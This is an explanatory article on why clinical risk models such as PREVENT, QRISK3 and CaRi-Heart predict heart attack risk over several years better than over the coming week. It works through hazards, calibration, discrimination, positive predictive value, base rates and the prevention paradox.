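# Why clinical risk models predict multi-year risk better than imminent acute events

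## What is the difference between a ten-year risk and a forecast for the coming week?

A clinical risk model is a formula that uses facts about a patient, such as age and blood pressure, to estimate the probability of a medical event within a stated time. For example, after a routine check, a doctor might put the ten-year risk of a heart attack at 10% for a 58-year-old with no history of heart disease. In *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, a summary of the 2026 US cholesterol guideline, Khan and Eaton class a ten-year risk of 10% or more as high and call for a high-intensity statin (a cholesterol-lowering drug). Their figure includes strokes as well as heart attacks, so it is only roughly comparable to this patient's.

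Suppose the patient then asks about next week. If the ten-year risk is spread evenly over the decade, the risk for that week is about 1 in 4,950. This is a valid probability, but the doctor would give the same figure to everyone with the same test results, and would give it again the week after.

The 10% describes a group. For explaining a result to a patient, the American Heart Association's *PREVENT Equations Frequently Asked Questions* suggest the wording "X out of 100 people like you", where "like you" means having similar risk factors. Of 100 such people, about 10 will have a heart attack before they turn 68. The model does not predict which 10 people this will be, or in which of the roughly 522 weeks each heart attack will happen.

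### From ten years to seven days

The prediction horizon is the length of time a prediction covers, which is ten years in the doctor's estimate and seven days in the patient's question. It needs careful wording, because a model built to predict one thing does not predict another that merely sounds similar. *The Framing of machine learning risk prediction models* (Lauritsen, Thiesson and colleagues, 2021) lists several questions that sound much alike: whether a patient will have the event within the next 12 hours, in exactly 12 hours, between 8 and 12 hours from now, or at some point during the current hospital stay.

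Cumulative risk is the probability that the event occurs within the horizon. The patient's cumulative risk is 10% at ten years and must be lower at five. The base rate is the proportion of all the people assessed who have the event within the horizon. If a clinic assesses 1,000 people and 100 of them have a heart attack within ten years, the ten-year base rate is 10%. If one of the 1,000 has a heart attack in the first month, the one-month base rate is 0.1%.

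The hazard is the rate at which the event occurs at a given moment among people who have not yet had it. If 2,000 people are free of heart attacks on New Year's Day and about 21 have one during the year, the hazard is a little over 0.01 per year. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, explain that the hazard and the chance of staying free of the event carry the same information, so that anyone who has one can work out the other. With $h(u)$ for the hazard at time $u$, the cumulative risk by time $t$ is

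$$R(t) = 1 - \exp\left(-\int_0^t h(u)\,du\right)$$

The formula comes from dividing the period into many short steps of length $\Delta$. The chance of getting through one step without the event is about $1 - h\Delta$. Getting through the whole period requires getting through every step, so we multiply these chances. As the steps shrink, the product approaches the exponential above. Subtracting that exponential from 1 gives the chance that the event happens during the period.

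In the simplest case, the hazard $h$ is constant and the risk over $t$ years is $1 - e^{-ht}$. A ten-year risk of 10% then requires $h = -\ln(0.9)/10$, or about 0.0105 per year, and the same formula gives the risk for any shorter horizon.

| Prediction horizon | Cumulative risk | About one person in |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 10% | 10 |
| One year | 1.05% | 95 |
| 30 days | 0.087% | 1,160 |
| Seven days | 0.020% | 4,950 |
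| One day | 0.0029% | 34,700 |

(Dividing 10% by 522 weeks gives nearly the same weekly figure, 0.019%. It comes out slightly low because people who have had their heart attack leave the pool, and the rate among those who remain has to be a bit higher to make up the 10 in 100.)

Assuming a constant hazard is convenient but leaves out several things, most obviously ageing. If the hazard doubles smoothly between ages 58 and 68 and the ten-year risk is still 10%, the risk is about 1 in 7,100 in the first week and about 1 in 3,600 in the last. Hazards follow different patterns in other conditions. Clark and colleagues give examples of a hazard that rises for leukaemia patients, one that falls for people recovering from surgery, and one that rises and then falls for tuberculosis patients.

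The assumption also hides differences between people to whom the model assigns the same risk. A group with an average ten-year risk of 10% might contain 20 people whose true risk is 30% and 80 whose true risk is 5%. The weekly risk is about 1 in 1,460 for the higher-risk people and about 1 in 10,200 for the lower-risk people. A calculation with a single hazard also ignores that some people will die of something else before they can have a heart attack.

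A person's hazard may jump for a few days and then settle again, which matters most for a weekly forecast. A ten-year risk of 10% is equally compatible with a flat hazard or with long quiet stretches broken by short dangerous ones. Even so, only a very large jump would change the weekly forecast much. If a patient with this ten-year risk had fifty times their average hazard for one week, their risk for that week would be about 1%.

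Long-range models are mostly built in a way that cannot represent such a jump. Hunter and Kelleher (2022), in *A review of risk concepts and models*, describe the two usual methods for predicting a first stroke, and the same methods serve for heart attacks. Logistic regression estimates whether the event happens inside the window and disregards when, so a stroke in year one counts the same as a stroke in year ten. Cox regression does use the timing. Its equation is

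$$h(t, X) = h_0(t)\,e^{\sum \beta_i X_i}$$

where $h_0(t)$ is a baseline hazard, the $X_i$ are the patient's risk factors and the $\beta_i$ are their weights. The risk factors, measured once, multiply the baseline up or down. One patient's hazard can be three times another's, but in the standard version both curves have the same shape, and nothing in the equation can put one patient's peak in next week and the other's in year six. That would take information that itself changes from week to week.

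### Scores for the clinic and scores for the ward

The 58-year-old's 10% comes from a type of score that a doctor calculates once, at a clinic visit, for people who are mostly well. A current American example is PREVENT, a set of equations for heart attack, stroke and heart failure. Researchers developed it on data from more than 6.5 million US adults, according to the American Heart Association's *What PREVENT can tell you about heart disease risk* (2026). The required inputs are age, sex, systolic blood pressure, cholesterol, kidney function, body mass index, diabetes, smoking, and use of drugs for blood pressure or cholesterol. Most of these change little in a week. PREVENT estimates risk over ten years and, for younger adults, also over thirty. Other scores of this type cover five to seven years, or a whole lifetime.

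Cardiologists often call ten-year risk "short-term", which makes sense in comparison with lifetime risk but can confuse readers from other fields. The American College of Cardiology's *Risk Assessment* gives the physician Donald Lloyd-Jones's reasons for using ten years. A ten-year estimate identifies the patients most likely to benefit from drugs in the near term, which makes treatment safer and more cost-effective, and solid data on present-day risks require a fairly short follow-up. But young people nearly always appear to be at low risk over ten years. In survey data from 2003 to 2006, 82% of US adults had a low short-term risk, and about two thirds of those had a high predicted lifetime risk. The time horizon can even change which group has the higher risk. In one analysis that Hunter and Kelleher cite, women aged 55 had a lower ten-year risk of stroke than men of the same age but a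 higher lifetime risk.

The other family of models is used in hospitals, on people who are already ill. Early warning scores estimate the chance that a patient on an ordinary ward will soon deteriorate, which researchers commonly define as dying on the ward or moving to intensive care. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine-learning score that estimates this risk over the next 24 hours. It uses 97 inputs, and the most influential include the patient's highest breathing rate and lowest systolic blood pressure over the past day. The software recalculates the score whenever a new observation enters the patient's record. In the study's live test, patients had a median of 74 observations per hospital stay. Another widely available score, the Epic Deterioration Index, updates every 15 minutes from 31 measures, according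 to *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*. Most of the models in the review *Machine Learning–Based Early Warning Systems for Clinical Deterioration* predict between 30 minutes and 72 hours ahead.

The ward models receive regular new measurements, which the clinic score lacks, and they predict a much more common event. *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* (Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues, 2015) puts deterioration at about 2 per 100 patient-days. The 58-year-old's one-day risk of a heart attack is about 1 in 34,700, nearly 700 times lower. The comparison is loose because the events and the patients differ, but a gap of that size matters more than most refinements to a model.

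### How to tell whether a forecast is any good

Suppose a clinic scores 1,000 people and follows them for ten years, and 100 of them have heart attacks.

Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Among people given a 10% risk, about 10 in 100 should have the event; if 20 do, the model underestimates risk. A well-calibrated model can still fail to distinguish people at higher risk from those at lower risk. For example, a model that gave all 1,000 people the same 10% risk would match the overall event rate exactly. Similarly, giving everyone a weekly risk of 0.02% might be accurate for the group every week but useless as a warning.

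Discrimination is a model's ability to give higher scores to people who have the event (cases) than to people who do not (non-cases). The usual measure is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the share of case and non-case pairs in which the case has the higher score. With 100 cases and 900 non-cases, there are 90,000 pairs. If the case has the higher score in 72,000 of them, the AUROC is 0.80. The AUROC ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking.

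The AUROC depends only on the order of the predicted risks. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that dividing every predicted probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, although the predictions would be far too low. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, show the practical effect of a less extreme error by comparing two British ten-year scores with almost identical AUROCs, 0.771 and 0.776. The second score overestimated risk, and at a treatment threshold of 20% it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for the first.

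The C-index is the counterpart of the AUROC for data that record when each event happened. Suppose Ann, with a risk score of 15%, has a heart attack in year two; Bob, with 6%, has one in year seven; and Carol, with 8%, reaches year ten without one. The scores correctly rank Ann above Bob and Carol, but wrongly rank Carol above Bob. Two of the three pairs are in the right order, so the C-index is 0.67. If Dan moves away in year three, still well, he can be compared with Ann but not with Bob, because nobody knows whether he had a heart attack before Bob did.

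The C-index is calculated from event times, but it measures how well a model predicts the order of events, not when they happen. *Position* (Lillelund, Qi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts every event to happen twice as late as it does. The model still ranks the events correctly, so its C-index stays high. A ten-year score can therefore have an excellent C-index without giving a usable date.

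The remaining measures apply once someone sets a threshold and acts on it. Suppose the clinic flags all 240 people who score above the threshold, and 60 of them go on to have heart attacks.

- Sensitivity is the share of people who have the event whom the model flags: 60 of 100, or 60%.
- Specificity is the share of people who do not have the event whom the model leaves unflagged. The clinic flagged 180 of the 900 without needing to and left 720 alone, so this is 80%.
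- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the event within the horizon: 60 of 240, or 25%.

Sensitivity looks only at people who have the event and specificity only at people who do not. PPV mixes the two groups, so it depends on how large each one is. Romero-Brufau and colleagues give the formula, here with "base rate" for their "prevalence":

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{base rate})}$$

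With the clinic's numbers, the positive predictive value (PPV) is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.18), which is again 25%. A shorter horizon lowers the base rate, which lowers PPV unless sensitivity or specificity improves enough to compensate.

### What "predicts poorly" can mean

People who say that models predict the coming week poorly may mean that the models rank patients badly, that most of their alarms are false, or that the alarms come too late to be useful. Shortening the forecast horizon affects each of these problems differently.

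A shorter horizon need not make a model worse at ranking patients. If hazards are constant, patients rank in the same order by weekly risk as by ten-year risk. With fresh measurements, the ranking can improve as the event gets closer. *Machine Learning–Based Early Warning Systems for Clinical Deterioration* gives an example in which the AUROC was 0.88 at the onset of deterioration and 0.74 four hours earlier. That gain is less useful than it looks, because a patient whose blood pressure has already collapsed is easy to rank.

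A short horizon lowers the share of alarms that are true. Even on hospital wards, where acute events are relatively common, a model can rank patients well and still raise frequent false alarms. The model that Churpek and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.834 across 21 hospitals in their retrospective data. Its PPV was 14.2% at the higher of its two alert thresholds and 9.0% at the lower one. About nine in ten scores above the lower threshold were therefore not followed by death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours.

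Researchers disagree about whether this makes the AUROC a bad measure. Romero-Brufau and colleagues think it can mislead hospitals that are choosing a warning system, because it contains no information about the base rate. Van Calster and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, see no grounds for calling it misleading when events are rare, though they agree that it is not enough on its own. They disagree less than it seems, because the AUROC is a sound measure of how well a model ranks patients, but a nurse who has to respond to the alarms needs to know how likely each one is to be correct.

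Lead time is the time between an alert and the event, or between an alert and the moment clinicians recognise the condition. Scores with nearly the same AUROC can have very different lead times. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 hospital stays. The National Early Warning Score had an AUROC of 0.829 and the Rothman Index 0.828, but at the high-risk threshold the median lead time was 8 hours for the National Early Warning Score and 0 hours for the Rothman Index.

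The Rothman Index's median warning time was zero because the researchers counted a missed event as zero hours of warning, and at that threshold the index missed just over half of the patients who deteriorated. For a quarter of the events, it gave 42 hours or more. The contrast in warning time is therefore partly a difference in sensitivity. Even two models with the same AUROC can differ in sensitivity once each has a fixed threshold.

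A short horizon limits how early an alarm can come, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum lead time. An alarm with a seven-day horizon counts as correct whether the heart attack comes six days or six minutes later. How much warning is enough depends on what staff can do with it. Edelson and colleagues say the ideal lead time is unknown, but cite evidence that moving a patient to intensive care within four to six hours of the first signs of deterioration may improve the outcome. More warning is not always better. For sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* cautions that an alarm more than half a day ahead may not prompt any specific treatment and may add to the alerts that staff learn to ignore.

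## How good are ten-year scores, and why do many heart attacks strike people they rate as low risk?

Ten-year scores rank people moderately well, and their average predictions are usually close to the observed risk in populations like the ones they came from. Khan, Matsushita and colleagues (2024) tested PREVENT, the American score described above, on about 3.3 million people whose records they had not used to build it. In *Development and Validation of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, they report a median C-index of about 0.79 in women and 0.76 in men. The median calibration slope, which equals 1 when observed risk rises in step with predicted risk, was 1.03 in women and 0.94 in men. The slope varied between datasets, and for women the middle half of the datasets ranged from 0.81 to 1.16.

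QRISK3, the score that British family doctors use, has a higher reported C-index than the American scores. Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle (2017), in *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms*, found a C-index of 0.88 in women and 0.86 in men. These figures are hard to compare with the American ones because a C-index depends on who is in the sample. The QRISK3 test covered ages 25 to 84, and a pair made up of a 30-year-old and an 80-year-old is easy to rank. Among people who are all 58, the score would do worse because age, its most useful input, would no longer help to rank them.

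Newer models use far more of the medical record. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (2025) describes Delphi-2M, an adaptation of the type of neural network behind chatbots. It treats a person's diagnoses as a sequence and estimates the rate at which each of more than 1,000 diseases will appear. Its developers trained it on 0.4 million participants in UK Biobank, a long-running study of British volunteers, then tested it on 1.9 million Danes without adjusting it. Its accuracy was comparable to that of existing models for single diseases. Covering many diseases with one model is useful, but it offers little advantage to a patient who only wants to know about heart attacks.

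Zhu, Weckstein and colleagues (2026), in *DT-Transformer*, tested how a similar model's accuracy changes with the prediction horizon. They trained it on the records of 1.7 million patients of a large Massachusetts health system, partly because UK Biobank's volunteers are an unusual group. They measured the AUROC for 896 categories of disease, comparing people only with others of the same sex and similar age. For a patient's next new diagnosis, which came a median of 42 days later, the median AUROC was 0.871. It stayed above 0.75 up to a year ahead and above 0.70 at three years. Predictions from age and sex alone scored about 0.65 at every horizon, so the patient's diagnostic history became less useful as the horizon lengthened.

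The researchers then ran a stricter test, predicting first diagnoses made during 2024 from records that stopped at the end of 2022. The median AUROC was 0.713. For deaths, the model did slightly worse than age and sex alone (0.693 against 0.716). Its predicted yearly rates still tracked the observed rates across rare and common diseases.

In these records, ranking people by risk gets harder as the horizon lengthens. If multi-year models are still more dependable in practice, the reason must be something other than better ranking.

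### Why a long window helps

The causes that ten-year scores measure change slowly or, like age, predictably. A man who smokes at 58 has probably smoked for decades, and the damage to his arteries will still be there at 63. A blood pressure reading taken today therefore helps predict risk in year seven as well as next month.

NICE's *CaRi-Heart for predicting cardiac risk in adults with suspected coronary artery disease* (2026), a planning document from the body that advises the health service in England, describes how a heart attack usually happens. Fatty plaques build up on the inside walls of the arteries that supply the heart. Over time a plaque may become inflamed and rupture, and a blood clot can then block the artery. The inputs to a ten-year score provide a fair amount of information about the build-up but almost none about which day a plaque will rupture.

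Errors in timing matter less when the window is long, so a ten-year score doesn't need to date a heart attack to within a year. No score in use comes close to doing that, but suppose a model could, with every error up to a year either way equally likely. If heart attacks are spread evenly over time, the model would wrongly place about 2.5% of the ten-year cases beyond the window, all of them from near its end. If it had to predict the week, it would be right about 1 time in 104, because its errors range over 104 weeks.

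A ten-year window also provides enough events to fit and check a model. Among 10,000 people with an average ten-year risk of 5%, about 500 will have an event over the decade, but only about one will have it in the first week. A count of 500 typically varies by about 22 either way by chance, so if the model underestimates risk by a fifth, the error will be obvious. If the model predicts one event in the first week, there will be none more than a third of the time, even if the model is perfect.

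Researchers could still collect the same 500 events by repeating the weekly forecast 522 times on the same people. But the forecasts would differ from one another only if researchers took new measurements each week, and nobody does that for people who are mostly well.

Ten years is long enough for people to start taking statins, quit smoking, or die of something else, and by the time follow-up ends, the data reflect the medicine of a decade ago. These problems grow with the length of the prediction window and are worst for models that try to predict lifetime risk.

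### Thirty years, or the rest of a lifetime

Over a long enough period, a model must allow for the people who die of other causes before they can have a heart attack. Write $h_1$ for the hazard of the event and $h_2$ for the hazard of dying of anything else first. The cumulative risk becomes

$$R(t) = \int_0^t h_1(u)\,\exp\left(-\int_0^u \big(h_1(s)+h_2(s)\big)\,ds\right)du$$

The exponential is the chance of reaching time $u$ alive and free of the event. Multiplying it by $h_1(u)$ gives the event rate at that moment among everyone who started, and the integral adds up these rates over time.

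Suppose $h_1$ is 0.02 per year and $h_2$ is 0.03. Over 30 years, ignoring other deaths gives a risk of 45%, while the correct figure is 31%. Over ten years the figures are 18% and 16%, and over a week they are practically the same.

Bijkerk, Kist and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of horizon matters in *Comparison of different long-term cardiovascular disease risk prediction horizons*. They applied one model, LIFE-CVD2, to 364,003 Dutch people aged 35 to 69 without cardiovascular disease or diabetes. The model accounts for other causes of death and had a C-index of 0.77 in an earlier test on the same records. For each of four horizons, they identified the 10% of people at highest risk.

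| Horizon | Median risk in the whole population | Mean age of the top tenth | Overlap with the ten-year top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 2.7% | 61 | |
| 30 years | 14.7% | 64 | 46% |
| To age 80 | 14.3% | 45 | 18% |
| To age 95 | 32.8% | 48 | 20% |

So the same model, using the same data on the same people, picks out a largely different high-risk group when it predicts risk to age 80 instead of risk over ten years. Over a fixed ten years, older people have more events. Predicting to age 80 gives a 35-year-old 45 years in which to have an event and a 69-year-old only 11. This offsets the effect of age, so the ranking depends more on smoking, cholesterol and blood pressure.

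The researchers also estimated the benefit of treatment, assuming it lowered blood pressure and cholesterol for life. Treating the top tenth by risk to age 80 gave a median of 2.6 extra years free of cardiovascular disease per person, compared with 1.9 years for the group chosen by ten-year risk. But the first group was younger and would take pills for a median of 36 years rather than 22. Per ten years of treatment, the ten-year group gained slightly more, 10 months compared with 9.

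These gains are all model estimates, because nobody has followed people from age 35 to 95 while they took these drugs. LIFE-CVD2 uses a life table, a list of yearly risks by age, so it bases a 35-year-old's risk at 70 on its estimates for 70-year-olds generally. That estimate will be too high if heart disease becomes rarer over the next 35 years, and too low if obesity pushes the rates up. A ten-year score also depends on assumptions about the future, but they cover a shorter period, and researchers can check the score against completed follow-up.

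### When two good models disagree about one patient

Ten-year scores work best in the populations they were developed for. Of the two scores that Van Calster and colleagues found to rank British men about equally well, one was a version of the Framingham equations, which come from a study of one town in Massachusetts. It was poorly calibrated for British men and overestimated their risk. To address this problem, LIFE-CVD2 has separate versions for four regions of Europe with different rates of heart disease.

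Changes in disease rates over time have a similar effect. Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019), in *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, found that the rate of cardiovascular disease in English records fell by about 4% a year, after allowing for risk factors. That compounds to a fall of about a third over ten years. A model that pools many years of records and ignores this trend will overestimate risk for later patients.

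They mainly wanted to see how such choices affect individual patients' scores. Using the records of about 3.9 million people, they rebuilt the QRISK score in several ways, each adding a reasonable refinement, such as an allowance for the falling trend or for differences between regions. Among women whose risk was 9 to 10% in the first version, 95% had risks between 4.4% and 16.3% in the most refined version. The C-index stayed between 0.86 and 0.87. Doctors in England usually offer a statin when ten-year risk reaches 10%, so whether many of these women would be offered one depends on the statistician's modelling choices.

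Li, Sperrin and colleagues (2020) found the same thing across a wider range of methods. In *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models in predicting clinical risks of individual patients*, they compared 19 models on 3.6 million English patients. The models had similar C-indexes, about 0.87, but gave the same patients different risks. For patients with a QRISK3 risk of about 10%, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) predicted risks of 2.9% to 9.2%, and a neural network predicted 2.4% to 7.2%. Part of this disagreement is error, because some of the models treated patients who had left their practice as if they had stayed well, and so underestimated risk.

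The usual measures miss such disagreements because they average over everyone. Most of the pairs of people compared in a C-index are easy to rank, and two models can agree on those while ranking the people in the middle differently. Suppose score A gives 1,000 people a risk of 10% each, and score B gives half of them 5% and the other half 15%. If the halves have 25 and 75 events, both scores are well calibrated and B is more informative. If they have 50 events each, B is wrong about all 1,000 people, although its average prediction is correct. To find out which is true, researchers need to track outcomes in the people on whom the two scores disagree, rather than calculate a C-index for the whole population.

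An older question is whether a patient has one true risk that a score can get right or wrong. The cardiologist John McEvoy, interviewed in *The Risk-Prediction Conundrum* (Ryan, 2014), thinks not. He calls individual risk an oxymoron and regards risk as a property of groups. He argues that the confidence interval for one person would run from 0% to 100%. So he tells a patient that of 100 people exactly like him, 15 on average would have a heart attack in ten years, and never that "your risk" is 15%.

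John Brush, a doctor who replied to the interview, doubted whether a confidence interval around one person's estimate makes sense, given that the calculator returns the same answer every time. Brush has a point, because a range from 0% to 100% reflects only that the heart attack will either happen or not, and it would be the same for a superb model and a useless one. A different interval could show how precisely the data determine the 15% estimate. McEvoy agreed that statisticians can calculate this, though doing so is complex. Even that interval would leave out the disagreement that Pate and colleagues found, because the calculation takes the choice of model as given.

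Another doctor, Carol Vassar, pointed out that the 100 people in McEvoy's explanation match the patient only on the facts entered into the calculator. She suggested that adding a heart scan to the calculation would give a better-matched group, but the answer would still be about a group.

The 58-year-old belongs to many groups at once, which seems to explain some of the disagreement between scores. He is one of the people his age, one of those who also have his blood pressure, and one of the still fewer who also have a father who had a heart attack at 50. Each group has its own ten-year rate, and a model can be correct about any of them. Narrower groups are more informative until they contain too few people to measure a rate, and no one can observe a frequency in a group of one. Clinical data can't settle whether he has an individual probability between 0 and 1 or whether his outcome is already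 determined.

A model should still get the rate right for its own group. Uncertainty about individual patients matters less for treatment than one might fear because, as McEvoy says, doctors see many patients, and decisions based on a calibrated score will be right on average across all of them.

### Heart attacks in the low-risk group

*Current Heart Attack Screening Tools Are Not Optimal*, from the New York hospital group Mount Sinai, describes a study its researchers published in November 2025 that seems to show the scores failing badly. The researchers took 474 patients under 66 who had no known coronary artery disease and had come to two of the group's hospitals with a first heart attack. They calculated the ten-year risk a doctor would have estimated for each patient two days earlier.

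The percentages are based on 465 of these patients. Using the ASCVD score, the older American score that PREVENT is replacing, 209 of them (45%) fell below 7.5% and would not have qualified for a statin or further tests. The same was true of 285 (61%) using PREVENT. The hospital group concluded that current tools miss nearly half of the people at risk.

The counts may be perfectly accurate, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. Imagine 10,000 people and a perfectly calibrated score.

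| Ten-year risk | People | Heart attacks in ten years | Share of all heart attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8,000 | 240 | 47% |
| 10% | 1,500 | 150 | 29% |
| 25% | 500 | 125 | 24% |
| All | 10,000 | 515 | 100% |

Nearly half of the heart attacks happened to people the score rated as low risk. The score predicted 240 heart attacks in that group, and 240 happened. Members of the low-risk group have about one eighth the risk of those in the high-risk group, but the low-risk group has so many heart attacks because it is sixteen times as large.

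The conclusion comes from confusing two proportions. In the table, 47% of the people who had heart attacks had low scores, but only 3% of the people with low scores had heart attacks. The Mount Sinai figures don't change the second proportion, so a doctor who tells a low-risk patient that a heart attack in the next ten years is unlikely will still be right 97% of the time.

Many people at small risk can produce more cases of a disease than a few people at high risk, as the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose argued in *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* (1985). One of his examples was Down's syndrome. The risk is much higher for older mothers, but mothers under 30 had about half of the affected babies because they had far more babies overall.

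Bijkerk and colleagues assume that lowering LDL cholesterol by 1 mmol/L, which a statin can do, cuts the rate of cardiovascular events by 22%. If so, treating the 500 high-risk people in the table would prevent about 27 heart attacks, or one for every 18 people treated. Treating all 8,000 low-risk people would prevent about 53, nearly twice as many, but only one for every 150 people treated. The population would benefit more from treating the low-risk group, even though most people in it would gain almost nothing. Rose called this the prevention paradox, and it was why he favoured measures that shift everyone's risk a little, such as less salt in food, alongside treatment for those at high risk.

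The Mount Sinai researchers measured sensitivity at a threshold. Among their patients, it was 55% for the ASCVD score and 39% for PREVENT. Sensitivity limits how many heart attacks a doctor can prevent by treating only people above the threshold. In the invented population, a 7.5% threshold has a sensitivity of 53%, about the same as the ASCVD score's.

The New York figures are probably low even as estimates of sensitivity. The study left out everyone aged 66 or over, the group that scores highest because age is the strongest influence on ten-year risk. It also could not include anyone whose high score had led to a statin that prevented the heart attack, so some people the score correctly identified are missing from the sample.

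Everyone in the study had a heart attack, so the data can't be used to calculate either score's calibration, positive predictive value (PPV) or specificity. Those calculations would also require knowing how many people in New York with the same scores stayed well.

The study therefore cannot show whether PREVENT is worse than the score it is replacing. PREVENT put 76 more of these patients below the threshold. It may have ranked them worse, or it may give lower numbers to everyone, including the many people who never have a heart attack. A score can always catch more cases by overestimating risk overall, as the Framingham version did in British men. The choice of threshold also matters. The study's categories put high risk above 20%, while the 2026 US guideline sets the cutoff at 10%.

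### Looking at the plaque itself

In the Mount Sinai study, some 60% of patients had no chest pain or breathlessness until less than two days before their heart attack, so waiting for symptoms leaves little time for prevention. Amir Ahmadi, the study's corresponding author, suggests that if scores and symptoms both miss many of the people who go on to have heart attacks, doctors should scan for silent plaque before it can rupture. The researchers say this approach needs more study.

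A scan can add a lot of information even when a score is well calibrated. Suppose a scan divides the 8,000 people at 3% into 1,600 whose risk is 11% and 6,400 whose risk is 1%. The two groups would still have 240 heart attacks in total, so the original 3% was correct, but 176 of them would now be in a group that a doctor would treat. Only 64 of the 515 heart attacks, about 12%, would then come from people rated as low risk.

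Whether that is worth doing depends on the costs and benefits. With the same 22% reduction, treating the 1,600 would prevent about 39 heart attacks over ten years, or about one for every 205 scans. The split in this example is invented, and a real scan might separate people less cleanly.

McEvoy made a similar case in 2014 for measuring calcium in the coronary arteries, a marker of plaque. He noted that people with no calcium have very low rates of heart attack. He also said nobody knew whether measuring a patient's plaque improved outcomes, and called for a trial. Vassar brought up the cost of the test and the radiation involved.

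The most advanced attempt to use scans in this way is CaRi-Heart, made by Caristo Diagnostics, a University of Oxford spin-out. On 2 December 2026 NICE recommended it for people who have a cardiac CT scan after chest pain, according to NIHR Oxford Biomedical Research Centre's *Groundbreaking AI technology that predicts heart attack risk approved for NHS use*. About 300,000 people in England have such a scan each year, and most have no serious blockage (around 81% in one large UK group). Hospitals usually reassure these patients and send them back to their family doctor, but some later have heart attacks.

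CaRi-Heart needs no extra scan. According to NICE, the software measures how the fat around the three main coronary arteries appears on the CT image, because this appearance changes when the artery next to the fat is inflamed. It converts the result to a percentile for the patient's age and sex. It combines this percentile with the plaque and narrowing visible on the scan and with risk factors such as smoking, diabetes and cholesterol to estimate the patient's risk of dying from heart disease within eight years. The version authorised in the United States in July 2026 uses a ten-year period, according to ConsultantLive's *CaRi-Heart Receives FDA De Novo Authorization for Coronary Inflammation*.

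This tool produces another multi-year probability, for a better-defined group, although the Oxford announcement says it "can predict heart attacks a decade in advance". A patient with a very high CaRi-Heart risk, which means 10% or more, still has up to a 90% chance of not dying from heart disease in those eight years, and the score doesn't indicate when a death would occur.

NICE restricted CaRi-Heart to research in March 2023, and NICE's *Review decision* (2025) sets out the evidence that led it to reconsider. One study followed 40,091 people who had the scan as part of their normal care, to see how often those with and without blocked arteries went on to have serious heart problems. Researchers tested CaRi-Heart on 3,393 of them, all in the UK. It predicted deaths from heart disease and other major cardiac events, both overall and in people without a serious blockage, and it improved on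 QRISK3 combined with a standard reading of the scan. But it appeared to overestimate risk in people with blocked arteries.

A third study, at four English hospital trusts, looked at whether the result changes doctors' treatment plans. Staff recorded their plans for 744 patients, then saw the CaRi-Heart report and recorded any changes. They changed the plan for 45% of patients, most often by starting a statin (24%) or raising the dose (13%). The newer NHS pilot went beyond planned changes, and around half of its more than 1,600 participants received a first statin prescription or a higher dose after CaRi-Heart reclassified their risk.

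The health benefits in the headlines come from a model. The Oxford team behind CaRi-Heart used it to estimate that the technology would prevent 12% of cardiac deaths, 11% of heart attacks, and 4% each of strokes and heart failure among people who have the scan. The model links the 3,393-person study and the doctors' changed plans to the known effects of statins, and it assumes that every patient takes the treatment as prescribed. NICE's reviewers were also unsure whether statins work equally well in each of CaRi-Heart's risk groups, because the trials grouped people differently.

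In November 2025 the reviewers found no direct evidence that using CaRi-Heart changes what happens to patients. The modelled benefit is plausible, since statins prevent heart attacks and the software leads doctors to prescribe more of them. But some of those patients might have received a statin anyway. Since December 2023, NICE has told doctors not to rule out a statin just because a patient's QRISK3 score is below 10%, and almost 900,000 more people in England received a cholesterol-lowering drug in 2023–24 than the year before. The NICE committee ideally wanted a study that used CaRi-Heart to choose treatment and followed patients long enough to see whether they had fewer heart attacks or deaths. It accepted that this might be difficult, and said it would settle for linked evidence of the kind the Oxford team later supplied.

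## How do base rates turn an accurate model into mostly false alarms?

Suppose a company sells a wristband that predicts who will have a heart attack in the next week, which ten-year scores aren't designed to do, with or without a heart scan. The wristband flags 80% of the people who will have a heart attack within the prediction horizon (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of everyone else unflagged (its specificity). If the readings follow bell curves of equal width in the two groups, this corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.93, which means the wristband ranks people better than any of the ten-year scores.

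Of 1,000 people who, like the 58-year-old, have a ten-year risk of 10%, 100 will have a heart attack within ten years. The wristband flags 80 of them, and it also flags 90 of the 900 who won't have one. So 80 of the 170 alarms are correct, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 47%.

If the horizon is shortened to seven days, 1,000 such people will most likely have no heart attacks, so the example needs a larger group. Among a million people, about 202 will have a heart attack that week, and the wristband flags 162 of them. It also flags a tenth of the other 999,798, which is 99,980 people. Only 162 of the 100,142 alarms are correct, a PPV of 0.16%.

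The wristband is as accurate as before, but there are now about 4,950 people without a heart attack for each person who has one during the week, compared with nine over ten years. The wristband wrongly flags a tenth of the people without one, so it produces about 495 false alarms for each person who has a heart attack that week.

The same sum works for any group. Among $N$ people with base rate $p$, there will be $N \times p \times \text{sensitivity}$ true alarms and $N \times (1-p) \times (1-\text{specificity})$ false ones. PPV is the number of true alarms divided by the total. $N$ cancels, which leaves the PPV formula given earlier. That formula is an application of Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of an alarm given a heart attack into the probability of a heart attack given an alarm:

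$$P(\text{event} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{event})\,P(\text{event})}{P(\text{alarm})}$$

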